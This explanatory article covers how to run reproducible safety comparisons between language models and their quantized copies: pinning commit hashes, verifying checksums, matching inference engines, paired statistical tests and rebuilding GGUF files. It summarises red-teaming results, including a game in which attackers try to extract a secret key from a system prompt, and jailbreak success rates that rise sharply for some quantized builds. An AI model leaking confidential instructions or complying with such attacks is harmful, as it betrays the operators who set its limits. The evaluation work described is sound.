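# Reproducible safety comparisons of language models: pinned weights, checksums and identical inference software

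## What a one-variable safety comparison requires

Safety testers measure how a language model handles harmful requests by sending it a fixed list of them and labelling every reply. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack got the model to comply. If each attack is a single prompt and every reply clearly refuses or clearly complies, the two rates add up to 100%. Often they don't, because some replies are partial or incoherent and some attackers try more than once. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the counting rule matters. A prompt that works on 1% of single tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so a one-try rate and a best-of-392 rate are different quantities, even for the same model.

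Testers usually run these measurements on a model as its developer published it. But according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies, which third parties often make with a single command. A safety comparison tests whether such a copy still refuses what the original refused, and the result is normally a difference between two refusal rates. For example, the original might refuse 80% of the requests and the copy 72%. Those 8 points measure the effect of compression only if nothing else changed between the two runs. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) lists sensitivity to the evaluation setup among the field's standing problems.

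### What quantization does to a weight

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Developers commonly publish them at 16 bits each, and this version serves as the full-precision baseline. Quantization stores the same weights in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight, for example, can take only 16 values. Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts* lists smaller files, faster operation and lower energy use as reasons to quantize, and rounding error in the weights as the drawback.

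The default scheme in MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, is simple enough to carry out by hand. It takes the weights in groups of 64, finds the smallest value β and the largest value α in the group, and divides the range between them into 15 equal steps. For a weight *w* at 4 bits:

- step size: *s* = (α − β) / 15
- stored integer: *q* = round((*w* − β) / *s*)
- restored weight: *s* × *q* + β

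Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Dividing this range of 0.75 into 15 steps makes each step 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is 0.42 above the minimum, or 8.4 steps, so the file stores the integer 8. On loading, the program restores the weight as 8 × 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.10. The weight has changed by 0.02, and no weight in this group can change by more than 0.025. With 8 bits, there would be 255 steps, and the same weight would be restored as about 0.1206.

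Each group also has to store its own *s* and β. At 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model in this format uses 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 3 billion weights then takes about 1.7 gigabytes instead of 6, which makes it small enough to fit comfortably on a phone when the 6-gigabyte version would not.

An error of 0.02 in one weight is harmless, but every input passes through all of the model's layers, and the errors together slightly change the probability of each candidate for the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most safety comparisons use greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, in which the program always picks the most probable token. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" 41% and "Sure" 40% as the opening of a reply, and rounding reverses the order. The reply then starts with "Sure" and the model continues from there, so a tiny numerical change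 can turn a refusal into compliance, or the other way round.

### Everything between the weights and the score

An arm is one of the model-plus-setup combinations in an experiment. Its refusal rate depends on at least six things besides the weight file, and each of them can differ between arms.

| Element | What it does | How two arms can come to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Holds the model's numbers | A newer upload under the same name; a conversion with other settings |
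| Tokenizer and chat template | Turn a conversation into the exact token sequence the model reads | A missing system prompt, an extra start token, another date |
| Inference engine | Runs the model and generates the text | Other arithmetic routines, other default settings |
| Hardware | Carries out the arithmetic | A different GPU that sums numbers in a different order |
| Decoding settings | Govern the choice of each token and the length of the reply | Another temperature, repetition penalty or length cap |
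| Prompts | Pose the harmful requests | Another subset or another wording |
| Judge | Labels each reply | Another model, another rubric, other error rates |

Any unintended difference of this kind is setup drift, and some of it is hard to see. For example, the chat template of Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in Kaya's study, inserts the current date into the prompt, so a tester who runs one arm on Monday and the other on Tuesday uses different prompts in each. Kaya fixed the date to prevent this.

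Testers probably change the inference engine by accident more often than any other element, since they tend to run the original model in one program and the compressed copy in another. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, define an engine as standalone software that can load a model and generate text from it. Widely used engines include vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. To isolate the engine's effect, they loaded every model at the same 16-bit precision, applied the chat template outside the engine, used greedy decoding and processed one prompt at a time on one type of GPU. The attack success rate against one model on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, still varied by 8.9 points across engines.

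The judge may be a person, a keyword rule or a second language model. Using the same judge for both arms is necessary but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the algebra. Let α now stand for the true attack success rate. Let TPR be the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. The rate that the tester should expect to measure is

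TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, 50% of each system's replies are harmful, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates of harmful replies still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. On the first, it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

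A compressed copy could run into this problem whenever its replies differ from the original's in a way that affects the judge. In Kaya's data, the model judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of replies cut off by the length cap, but on only 12.9% of replies that ended on their own. If quantization makes a model more long-winded, more of its replies will be cut off, and the judge's labels for it will contain more errors than those for the original. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge against a better standard for each system and reporting each system's error rates separately.

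### The same-engine baseline

In a hypothetical comparison, a tester runs a full-precision model in engine A, where it refuses 80% of harmful prompts. The 4-bit copy runs only in engine B, where it refuses 72%. The tester then runs the full-precision model in engine B as well, and it refuses 75%.

| Invented refusal rates | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80% | 75% |
| 4-bit | not run | 72% |

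The added arm, the same-engine baseline, shows that 5 points of the 8-point drop came with the change of engine, before any rounding, and 3 came with quantization. Without this arm, the tester would have attributed all 8 points to quantization.

The subtraction is always valid, since 80 − 72 = (80 − 75) + (75 − 72), but reading the 3 points as the effect of quantization in general assumes that the two effects add. Quantization would then also lower the result by 3 points in engine A, and the empty cell would hold 77%. If it held 79% instead, quantization would lower the result by 1 point in engine A and 3 in engine B. A tester who quantized first and then switched engines, going from 80 to 79 to 72, would attribute 1 point to quantization and 7 to the engine. Such an interaction could plausibly arise if some default in engine B left many prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance,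 because rounding could then push more of them across it.

Filling the fourth cell would settle the matter, but that may be impossible because quantized formats often run in only one engine. Without it, the comparison still supports a narrower claim, that in engine B the 4-bit copy refuses 3 points less than the original. That is enough for many purposes, particularly if people will use engine B. Kaya made this kind of comparison. Most of the builds in that study ran in Apple's software, but for the llama.cpp builds Kaya also converted the original 16-bit weights to llama.cpp's format and compared each 4-bit build with that version.

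Running both models in the same engine doesn't always isolate the effect of quantization, because the engine can affect one model more than the other. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3 70B on a pool of capability benchmarks. In vLLM, accuracy fell from 57.2% for the full-precision model to 17.7% for a 4-bit copy. The loss was much less severe when they spot-checked the same 4-bit file in Hugging Face's Transformers, and they suspect a bug in vLLM. Presumably the full-precision model never ran the faulty code. A loss that large is suspicious, but a 3-point loss from a bug would have passed for ordinary quantization damage. The obvious check is to repeat the test in a second engine when one is available.

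### Paired testing and the exact McNemar test

Even when only one variable changes, the two arms can differ by chance. When testing for this, it matters that both arms answer the same prompts. Nearly any version of the model will refuse the most blatant requests and comply with the mildest. These prompts don't help measure the difference between the arms, but a test that treats the arms as independent samples counts the variation between them as noise.

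Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full-precision model refuses 300 of 400 prompts. The 4-bit copy complies with 12 of those 300 but refuses 4 prompts that the original answered. The copy therefore refuses 292 prompts, or 73%, compared with 75% for the original. The paired shift is 2 percentage points, and the churn (the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction) is 16 out of 400, or 4%.

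The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 prompts on which the arms disagree. If quantization has no net effect, each of these prompts is equally likely to have flipped in either direction, so *p* is the probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4. Of the 65,536 possible sequences, 2,517 contain 12 or more heads and another 2,517 contain 12 or more tails. Together these make up 7.7% of the sequences, so *p* is about 0.08, and the tester cannot rule out chance at the customary threshold of 0.05.

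An unpaired test on the same data would give a *p* of about 0.5, because it puts the standard error of the difference at 3.1 points, while pairing reduces it to about 1. The exact calculation also matters, because McNemar's original formula, (12 − 4)² / (12 + 4) = 4, relies on an approximation that is too rough to trust with only 16 disagreements. It gives *p* = 0.046, just below the significance threshold, while the exact *p* is above it.

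The same 2-point shift can be strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how many flips lie behind it:

| Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal | Shift | Churn | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 points | 2% | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 points | 4% | 0.08 |
| 48 | 40 | 2 points | 22% | 0.46 |

High churn alone is therefore not a sign of damage. Kübler and colleagues show this with two 8-bit variants of Llama-3.1 8B that changed the score of nearly the same share of answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. One lost no measurable accuracy, while the other lost 0.8 points (*p* < 0.0001).

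They use a one-sided version of the test, which counts only splits in the direction of a loss. For the invented data, it gives a p-value of 0.04 instead of 0.08. A one-sided test makes sense if the only question is whether a compressed model got worse at its tasks. It is harder to defend for refusal, because quantization can make a model refuse more or less often. Kaya found one 4-bit build that complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than its original.

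A *p* of 0.08 also doesn't show that the copy is safe. If the same three-to-one pattern held over 800 prompts, with 24 flips against 8, *p* would fall to about 0.007. The extra prompts have to be separate requests, because rewordings of one request tend to flip together, and counting each as independent overstates the evidence. The test doesn't identify a cause either. If a tester compared full precision in engine A with 4-bit in engine B, the test would measure the combined effect of both changes, and the tester could attribute a small *p* to the wrong one.

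### Identical output, equal score, equal conclusion

"Reproducible" can mean three things in this setting, and it helps to keep them apart.

Bit-identical output is the strictest standard of reproducibility and requires a second run to produce exactly the same tokens for every prompt. This is sometimes attainable on one machine with one engine and greedy decoding. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same weights for each of two models and got the same text every time. Output usually differs across engines or GPUs because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. In 16-bit floating point (fp16), 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2048 unchanged, but adding the two 1s first gives 2, and the sum is 2050. Two correct programs that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore pick different tokens.

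Two runs can get the same score even when many of their individual answers differ. Pape and colleagues point out that two engines can reach the same accuracy by answering different questions correctly. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while accuracy went from 42.43% to 42.45%. Kaya found a similar pattern with an 8-bit build so close to the original that it serves as a null build. Most of its replies differed from the original's, but its refusal behaviour did not change significantly.

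Most readers of a safety comparison need laboratories to reach the same conclusion, even if their scores differ. One laboratory might measure refusal rates of 75% and 72%, and another, with a stricter judge, 68% and 65%. Both find that the 4-bit copy refuses 3 points less, and if both results pass the test, they support the same decision. Identical data can also lead to different conclusions. Two analysts with the same 400 pairs of replies will disagree about whether the 12-to-4 split is statistically significant if one runs a one-sided test and the other a two-sided one, so the choice of test, like everything else, has to be fixed before the data come in.

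## Model names, branches and commit hashes

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, ranked them publicly on its Open LLM Leaderboard by their scores on a fixed set of benchmarks. For a time, every entry gave the model's version as "main", which only means the current files. Aarsen, in *Convert branch revision into commit revision*, pointed out that nobody could reproduce a score exactly if the model changed after the evaluation, and asked for the exact version instead. For GPT-2, this would have been e7da7f221d5bf496a48136c0cd264e630fe9fcc8. The maintainers replied that a new release showed this value for each model.

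According to Hugging Face, a download that doesn't specify a version still fetches the latest files on "main". A safety tester who records only a model's name therefore hasn't recorded which weights they tested.

### How a repository stores a model

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, meaning a folder whose history the version-control program Git keeps. The repository of Phi-3-mini, a chat model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion weights, is typical:

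| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00002.safetensors, model-00002-of-00002.safetensors | The weights, split in two because of their size |
| config.json | The architecture, such as the number and width of the layers |
| tokenizer.json | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json | Tokenizer settings and the chat template |
| generation_config.json | Default settings for generation, such as the tokens that end a reply |
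| modeling_phi3.py | Python code that carries out the model's computation |

Whenever the publisher saves a change, Git records a commit, which describes the state of the whole folder at that moment. The name of the commit is a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits, which Git computes in steps:

1. It computes a hash from the contents of each file.
2. It lists the file names with their hashes and computes a hash from the list.
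3. It combines this hash with the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and the message, and computes the commit hash from the result.

If the publisher changes one character of the chat template, the hash of tokenizer_config.json changes, which changes the hash of the list and then the commit hash. A single commit hash therefore fixes the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template.

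A branch is a label on a commit. The default branch, "main", moves to the new commit each time the publisher adds one. A tag, such as "v1.0", normally stays on one commit, but the publisher can delete it and recreate it on another, so only the full commit hash always identifies the same files.

Different commit hashes don't necessarily mean different models, however. The latest of the 19 commits to Microsoft's *Phi-4-mini-instruct* only updated some web addresses. Testers who find that their two arms used different commits should compare the individual files before discarding the results.

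### The Phi-3-mini update of June 2024

In June 2024, Microsoft replaced the weights of Phi-3-mini and kept the name. The model card, Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, attributes the new version to additional post-training, the stage after the main training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Microsoft's own tests showed large gains on some tasks and small ones on others:

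| Benchmark | Original | June 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Output in JSON, a data format | 11.5 | 52.3 |
| Output in XML, another data format | 14.4 | 49.8 |
| Instructions Challenge | 24.6 | 42.3 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 23.7 | 30.6 |
| MMLU (questions from many school and university subjects) | 68.8 | 70.9 |

None of these benchmarks measures refusal. The additional post-training probably changed the refusal rate at least slightly, but the card includes no figure for it. It does include the commit hash of the previous version, so a tester can still download both versions and compare them.

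Several users objected to the unchanged name. In the discussion *Updated model should have a new version number*, one proposed names such as Phi-3.1-mini, and another noted that the repository with the model's copy in GGUF, the file format of the engine llama.cpp, still held the old version. Anyone who compared the two repositories then would have been comparing two different models. The updated original scores 52.3 on JSON output, and a copy made from the old weights would score about 11.5 even if quantization did no damage. A tester might well have blamed the drop of roughly 41 points on 4-bit rounding.

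Quantized copies can also change without notice. In *Silent swapping of Phi-3 mini model*, gsarti described a working setup that used a 4-bit copy of Phi-3-mini from Unsloth, which publishes quantized models. The setup began to perform worse for no apparent reason. Unsloth had moved the copy to another repository and put a new version under the old name. gsarti might never have looked for a cause if the change had been smaller.

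A comparison between an original model and its quantized build therefore needs a commit hash for each. The build's hash fixes the build's files, but it doesn't identify which version of the original they came from. In *Maybe note in the readme if this uses the new 'June release'*, HenkPoley had to ask the publisher of one copy of Phi-3-mini which version it came from.

### Large files and their checksums

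Git handles files of several gigabytes badly, so Hugging Face stores them separately and leaves a small text file called a pointer in the repository. The pointer's three lines give the version of the pointer format, the SHA-256 checksum of the large file and the file's size in bytes. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Git includes the pointer in the commit hash like any other small file, and the pointer contains the checksum of the weights, so the commit hash fixes the weights too, even though Git never reads them.

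The June 2024 update also covered a second Phi-3-mini, which accepts longer inputs. The pull request for it, *Update model* by gargamit, shows why file sizes are no substitute for checksums. Both weight files have new SHA-256 values, but their sizes stayed at exactly 4,972,489,328 and 2,669,692,552 bytes. This is expected, because retraining changes the values of the weights but not how many there are or how many bits each takes up. The pull request also changed the configuration, the chat template and the Python code, and turned off the setting that adds a start token to each prompt.

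To check a downloaded weight file by hand, a tester opens the file's page at the pinned commit, copies the SHA-256 shown there, runs `sha256sum` (or `shasum -a 256` on a Mac) on the local file, and compares the two. For small files, Hugging Face uses Git's own hash, which `git hash-object` computes. An ordinary SHA-1 tool gives a different value because Git puts a short header in front of the contents before hashing.

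Hugging Face also has a command, `hf cache verify`, that checks a whole model at once. According to hanouticelina (2025), who proposed it, the command lists the repository's files at a given revision, looks for files missing from either the repository or the local copy, and computes and compares the checksums.

The download folder normally stores each large file under its SHA-256, but Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that this name comes from the server's record of the file. If a disk error later damages the file, the name stays the same, and only recomputing the SHA-256 reveals the damage. A matching checksum shows that the local file is the one in the repository, but showing who made it would require the publisher's signature.

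### The requested revision and the resolved commit

Hugging Face's software lets the caller request a revision by branch, tag or full commit hash, and then resolves it to one commit. The local cache has a folder for each downloaded commit, named by its hash, and a text file for each branch or tag, which contains a commit hash. To find a cached file from "main", the software reads the hash in the text file named "main" and opens the folder named by that hash. If the caller supplies the full 40-digit hash, the software skips this lookup.

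The text file changes only when someone downloads from the branch again. Suppose one computer downloaded Phi-3-mini in May 2024 and has been offline since, while another downloaded it in July. Both will load "main" without an error, and their logs will look the same, but the first runs the original model and the second runs the update. A log should therefore include the commit that the software loaded, even if the script specified a branch.

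It is also possible to load files from two commits at once. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, usually fetches the files of a model one by one. In the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a contributor traces what happens in the source code:

1. The library fetches config.json first and notes which commit it came from.
2. For each further file, it looks in the cache under that commit.
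3. If the file isn't there, the library downloads it, but it asks the server for the revision that the caller originally gave.

If the caller passed "main" and the publisher updates the branch between the first and third steps, the configuration comes from the old commit and the weights from the new one. Another function, `snapshot_download`, avoids this by resolving the revision to a commit once and fetching everything from that commit. This account is based on one contributor's reading of the code, and nobody in the thread reports an actual mismatch. Mismatches are probably rare, because the publisher would have to update the branch during the few minutes of a download.

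Testers are more likely to mix commits by pinning one part of the model and forgetting another. The sample code on the Phi-3-mini card loads the weights in one call and the tokenizer in a second, and neither call specifies a revision. A tester who adds the old commit hash only to the first call gets the original weights with the updated chat template. The update added explicit support for system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), so the old weights might receive a kind of input that Microsoft hadn't trained them to handle. The program would run normally, but the tester would be measuring the refusal rate of a combination of weights and template that Microsoft never released. Passing the full hash in both calls prevents this with any download function.

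### How far results move under one name

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined how often researchers leave the model unclear and how much this can matter. They reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 gave too little detail to identify the model in any part of the work, for example because they omitted the commit or the quantization level, and another 9 gave too little detail for part of the work. None of these papers discussed the problem.

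The researchers measured the effect with a game in which the system prompt contains a secret key and an instruction to keep it confidential. An attacker tries to extract the key, and the attack succeeds if the key appears in the model's reply. They tested each model with about 1,000 attempts across 16 types of attack, at a temperature of 0.1. Scoring requires no judgement about what counts as harmful, which removes one source of error, but keeping a secret is different from refusing a harmful request.

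The first tests compared snapshots, the dated versions that OpenAI offers under one model name. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 4.63% of the time with the 1106 snapshot and 16.11% with the 0125 snapshot. In a paper, the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" alone could refer to either. The differences between snapshots of the other models were much smaller. For GPT-4, the rates were 9.56% and 8.05%, and with 1,000 attempts each, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

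The difference was larger in a separate experiment on detecting hateful tweets, where one GPT-4 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful tweets and another caught 41%. Evertz and colleagues were re-implementing a study that had named its model only as GPT-4.

For open models, they tried quantized builds from two sources. One was Ollama, which has its own library of models and identifies them by tags. The other was TheBloke, which they describe as an inference engine but which is really a Hugging Face account that published quantized copies of other developers' models. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

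| Model and source | Unquantized | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 18.21 | 14.29 | 15.69 | 18.61 | 15.49 | 40.95 | 69.52 |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 19.39 | 63.27 | 61.22 | 62.24 | 58.16 | 70.41 | 67.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 6.14 | 5.73 | 6.64 | 6.04 | 4.02 | 8.05 | 1.61 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 11.22 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 25.51 | 29.59 | 17.35 | 13.88 |
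| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 21.18 | 10.04 | 11.35 | 18.37 | 16.87 | 22.59 | 32.33 |

The two CodeLlama rows show similar rates for the unquantized model, 18.21% and 19.39%. At 4 bits, the rate falls slightly to 15.49% with Ollama's file and triples to 58.16% with TheBloke's. Two testers could therefore both report results for "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit", with one concluding that quantization does no harm and the other that it does severe harm.

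All seven percentages in the row for TheBloke's CodeLlama are exact fractions of 98 (57/98 is 58.16%, for instance), which suggests about 100 attempts per build instead of 1,000. The standard error of the 4-bit result would then be about 5 points, still far too small to explain a 39-point rise over the unquantized model.

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the vulnerability of TheBloke's CodeLlama, because the 8-bit build, which should be very close to the original, is as vulnerable as the 4-bit one. A wrong chat template or a difference in the software could raise the rate at every bit width. The appendix gives commits, bit widths and access dates for the models, but no engine versions or chat templates, so a reader can't tell whether either was the cause. Its list of commits also has two entries for Llama 2 7B and none for CodeLlama, presumably by mistake.

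Evertz and colleagues present these results as illustrations, not general estimates of the effect. For open models, they recommend reporting the repository, commit hash, quantization level and any fine-tuning. For commercial models, they recommend reporting the exact identifier, means of access and date, though nobody outside the provider can check the identifier against a file.

### What a commit hash leaves open

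A commit hash identifies the files in one repository but not how they are used afterwards. It doesn't fix the inference engine, which Pape and colleagues found can change the attack success rate by itself. The Phi-3-mini card lists the library versions that Microsoft used, such as Transformers 4.41.2, but Git doesn't install them, so a tester could run a newer version and the hash would be the same.

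A model's commit hash does not always fix the code that runs it. Some models come with their own Python files, which Transformers runs if the caller sets the option `trust_remote_code`. Phi-3-mini's configuration refers to files in its own repository, so the model's commit hash fixes them too. But a configuration can also refer to code in another repository, which Transformers takes from that repository's "main" branch unless the caller pins it with a separate setting, `code_revision`. The model's behaviour can then change although its own hash has not. Both arms of the comparison also need the same `trust_remote_code` setting. Transformers 4.41.2 includes its own code for Phi-3-mini, so the setting determines which of two implementations runs the same commit.

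The chat template in the repository is only a default. Many engines let the user supply a different one at start-up, and a test script can skip the template and assemble the prompt directly. Both arms can therefore have the correct commit hash and still send different text to the model. The simplest check is to save the token IDs that the model receives in each arm for a few prompts and compare them one by one.

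## Rebuilding a quantized file from its published weights

A checksum shows that a tester has the same quantized file as everyone else who downloaded it, but not that the file came from the weights its name suggests. If the third party who made it started from an older version, altered some weights or used a faulty tool, testers comparing safety would attribute any resulting change in behavior to quantization.

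The direct way to check a quantized file against its published weights is to repeat the conversion and compare the two files byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried this with GGUF files, each of which holds a whole model. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined records everything needed for an exact rebuild. In a small trial, however, they rebuilt most of the files after working out two settings the publisher hadn't listed.

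### What a signature shows

Some publishers digitally sign their models with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the publisher lists every file of the model with its hash and signs the whole list, so one signature covers the weights, tokenizer and configuration. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a free tool for this format, checks the signature on the list, hashes the user's local files and compares the results with the listed hashes.

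Sigstore is an open-source project that lets publishers sign models without guarding a private key for years. The publisher logs in, for example with a Google or GitHub account, and receives a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that only allows additions. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a company can monitor the log to catch a rogue insider who signs a model in its name.

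According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of them is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature on this copy shows that NVIDIA published exactly these files, but not that Meta trained the weights, so a user has to take NVIDIA's word for that or compare the files with Meta's.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. In an integrity claim, the signer attests that a model has a certain hash. In a provenance claim, the signer attests that a certain process produced the model from certain inputs. A generic property claim covers some other property, such as a benchmark score. CoSAI wants producers to sign every derived model anew, including quantized ones, but notes that a signature doesn't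 guarantee a model's performance. The signing tool currently makes integrity claims, and Sigstore describes trusted provenance as a future step.

Suppose a developer signs its 16-bit weights, and a third party converts them to a 4-bit file and signs that. Both signatures would be valid even if the third party had altered the model in between, because the second signature depends only on the 4-bit file and the third party's key. A signed provenance claim would put the third party on record as saying that the file came from the developer's weights, but the claim could be false. To check it, somebody has to recompute the 4-bit file from the signed weights, which works only if an honest conversion always gives the same bytes.

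### The five inputs

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as *Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*), where *Q* is the quantized file and *T* is the quantization program. The other letters stand for its inputs:

| Input | What it covers |
|---|---|
| *W*, weights | The full-precision model, usually a 16-bit GGUF file that the quantizer made from the developer's files |
| *θ*, recipe | The number format of each tensor (a tensor here is one table of weights, such as a matrix in one layer) |
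| *C*, calibration input | The importance matrix, if the quantizer used one |
| *M*, other contents | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |
| *E*, environment | The llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and compiler settings |

The label on a quantized file doesn't give the full recipe. "Q4_K_M" is a preset that assigns a format to each tensor, and not all tensors get 4 bits. Publishers can override the preset for individual tensors and keep the label.

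The importance matrix, or imatrix, holds statistics that indicate how much an error in each weight would matter. To make one, someone runs the full-precision model on a sample text and records the values that reach each tensor. The imatrix therefore depends on the weights, the text and the machine that ran the model.

The conversion may produce different bytes in two environments even when the other four inputs are the same. If so, a mismatch between a published file and a rebuild could mean either that someone tampered with the file or that the two people used different computers.

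### How llama.cpp picks the stored numbers

MLX's default scheme takes its step size directly from the smallest and largest weight in a group. llama.cpp's popular "k-quant" formats, such as Q4_K, work differently. They group weights into superblocks of 256 and divide each superblock into smaller blocks. Each block has a scale, a short integer code for every weight and, in some formats, a minimum. In formats without a minimum, the program restores a weight as scale × code. At 4 bits per code, two codes fit into one byte.

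For each block, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error. Take a block with the weights 0.14, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.70, and codes from 0 to 7. A scale of 0.14 gives the codes 1, 3, 3 and 5, which restore all four weights exactly. Simply matching the largest weight to the largest code would give a scale of 0.10 and the codes 1, 4, 4 and 7, which restore the weights as 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.70.

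Real blocks almost never fit exactly, so the program compares the total errors of many candidate scales. If there is an imatrix, errors in important weights count for more, so the program may choose a different scale for the same weights. Either way, two candidates can have nearly equal errors, and a difference in the last digit of the arithmetic can then change which one the program chooses.

Such differences arise when the program multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Some processors can do this as a single fused operation that rounds once, at the end. Otherwise, the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Fusing the two steps is called floating-point contraction, and the compiler determines whether it happens.

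For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.02 × 2.30 + 10.2. In separate steps, it rounds the product from 2.346 to 2.35, adds 10.2 to get 12.55, and rounds this to 12.6. With a fused operation, it gets 12.546 and rounds only once, to 12.5. Suppose also that this result is the error of a candidate scale, the best scale so far has an error of 12.6, and the program switches only to a scale with a smaller error. Only the fused version switches, so the two files contain different scales for this block and possibly different codes for many of its weights.

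Liu and Tsai tested this with one 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, and no imatrix. They quantized it into four formats with the same llama.cpp release on two computers, an Apple M4 (arm64) and a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Ten repeats on each machine gave identical files, but three of the four formats differed between the machines. Only Q8_0, an 8-bit format that doesn't use the scale search, matched. The standard compiler on the Mac fuses multiplication and addition by default, while llama.cpp's x86 build targeted a basic instruction set that has no fused operation.

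When they recompiled the program with the option `-ffp-contract=off`, which forbids fusing, all four formats matched. The loss in quality was negligible. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 10.744 for the 4-bit file from the default build and 10.750 for the one from the new build. This 0.06% rise could easily be due to chance, since the standard error was 0.005.

The contraction problem and its fix were already known. In July 2026, the developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs of a GGUF file so that others can rebuild it, had proposed the compiler option to llama.cpp in pull request 25353. The proposal was still open in September, so default builds on the two types of processor still produce different results.

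Fusing changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, and the median change was 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. The share of differing bytes grew with model size in tests up to 14 billion weights. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, not refusals, so the model could still refuse a borderline prompt with one file and answer it with the other. But any effect on the refusal rate is probably much smaller than that of 4-bit rounding itself. The bigger problem for a safety tester is that the files' hashes can't match when their bytes differ, even if nobody has tampered with them.

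### What popular repositories disclose

For their census, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferably a Q4_K_M, and read only its header, the first few megabytes, which contain the metadata. They also searched all the model cards for releases and build settings.

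| What an outsider can find | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and the imatrix, if any, counting weights in the base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, with the full-precision weights as a GGUF file in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release used for quantization | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type and contraction setting | 0 |

The figure of 148 is based on lenient criteria. For a quantized file of a fine-tuned model, the census accepts the parent model's weights as the source, even though they can't reproduce the file. It also treats a file with no record of an imatrix as made without one, although llama.cpp has an option to hide that record.

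The zero, on the other hand, reflects a stricter test than it seems to, because GGUF has no field for the build environment and so no header could have passed this part of the check. Publishers could have described their build on the model card, but only one did, and that card gave only partial settings. A verifier may still be able to rebuild a file without this record by trying likely environments until the hashes match. Liu and Tsai's trial shows that this works for at least 3 of the 198 files, but nobody has measured how many others it works for.

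### The trial rebuilds

The trial used four repositories from bartowski, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantized models and discloses more than most such accounts. Each repository includes a full-precision GGUF file, the imatrix and the name of the llama.cpp release used. One contains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the others contain Qwen3.5 models with about 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. Liu and Tsai rebuilt a Q4_K_M and a Q8_0 file for each model. They compared the SHA-256 hash of each tensor rather than of the whole file, because llama.cpp writes the imatrix's local path into the metadata.

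The table shows how many tensors matched the published file. "Card only" rebuilds used the release, imatrix and format named on the card. "Recipe" rebuilds also copied each tensor's format from the published file.

| File | Tensors | Card only, x86 | Recipe, x86 | Recipe, arm64 | Recipe, arm64, no fusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q4_K_M (each) | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
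| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
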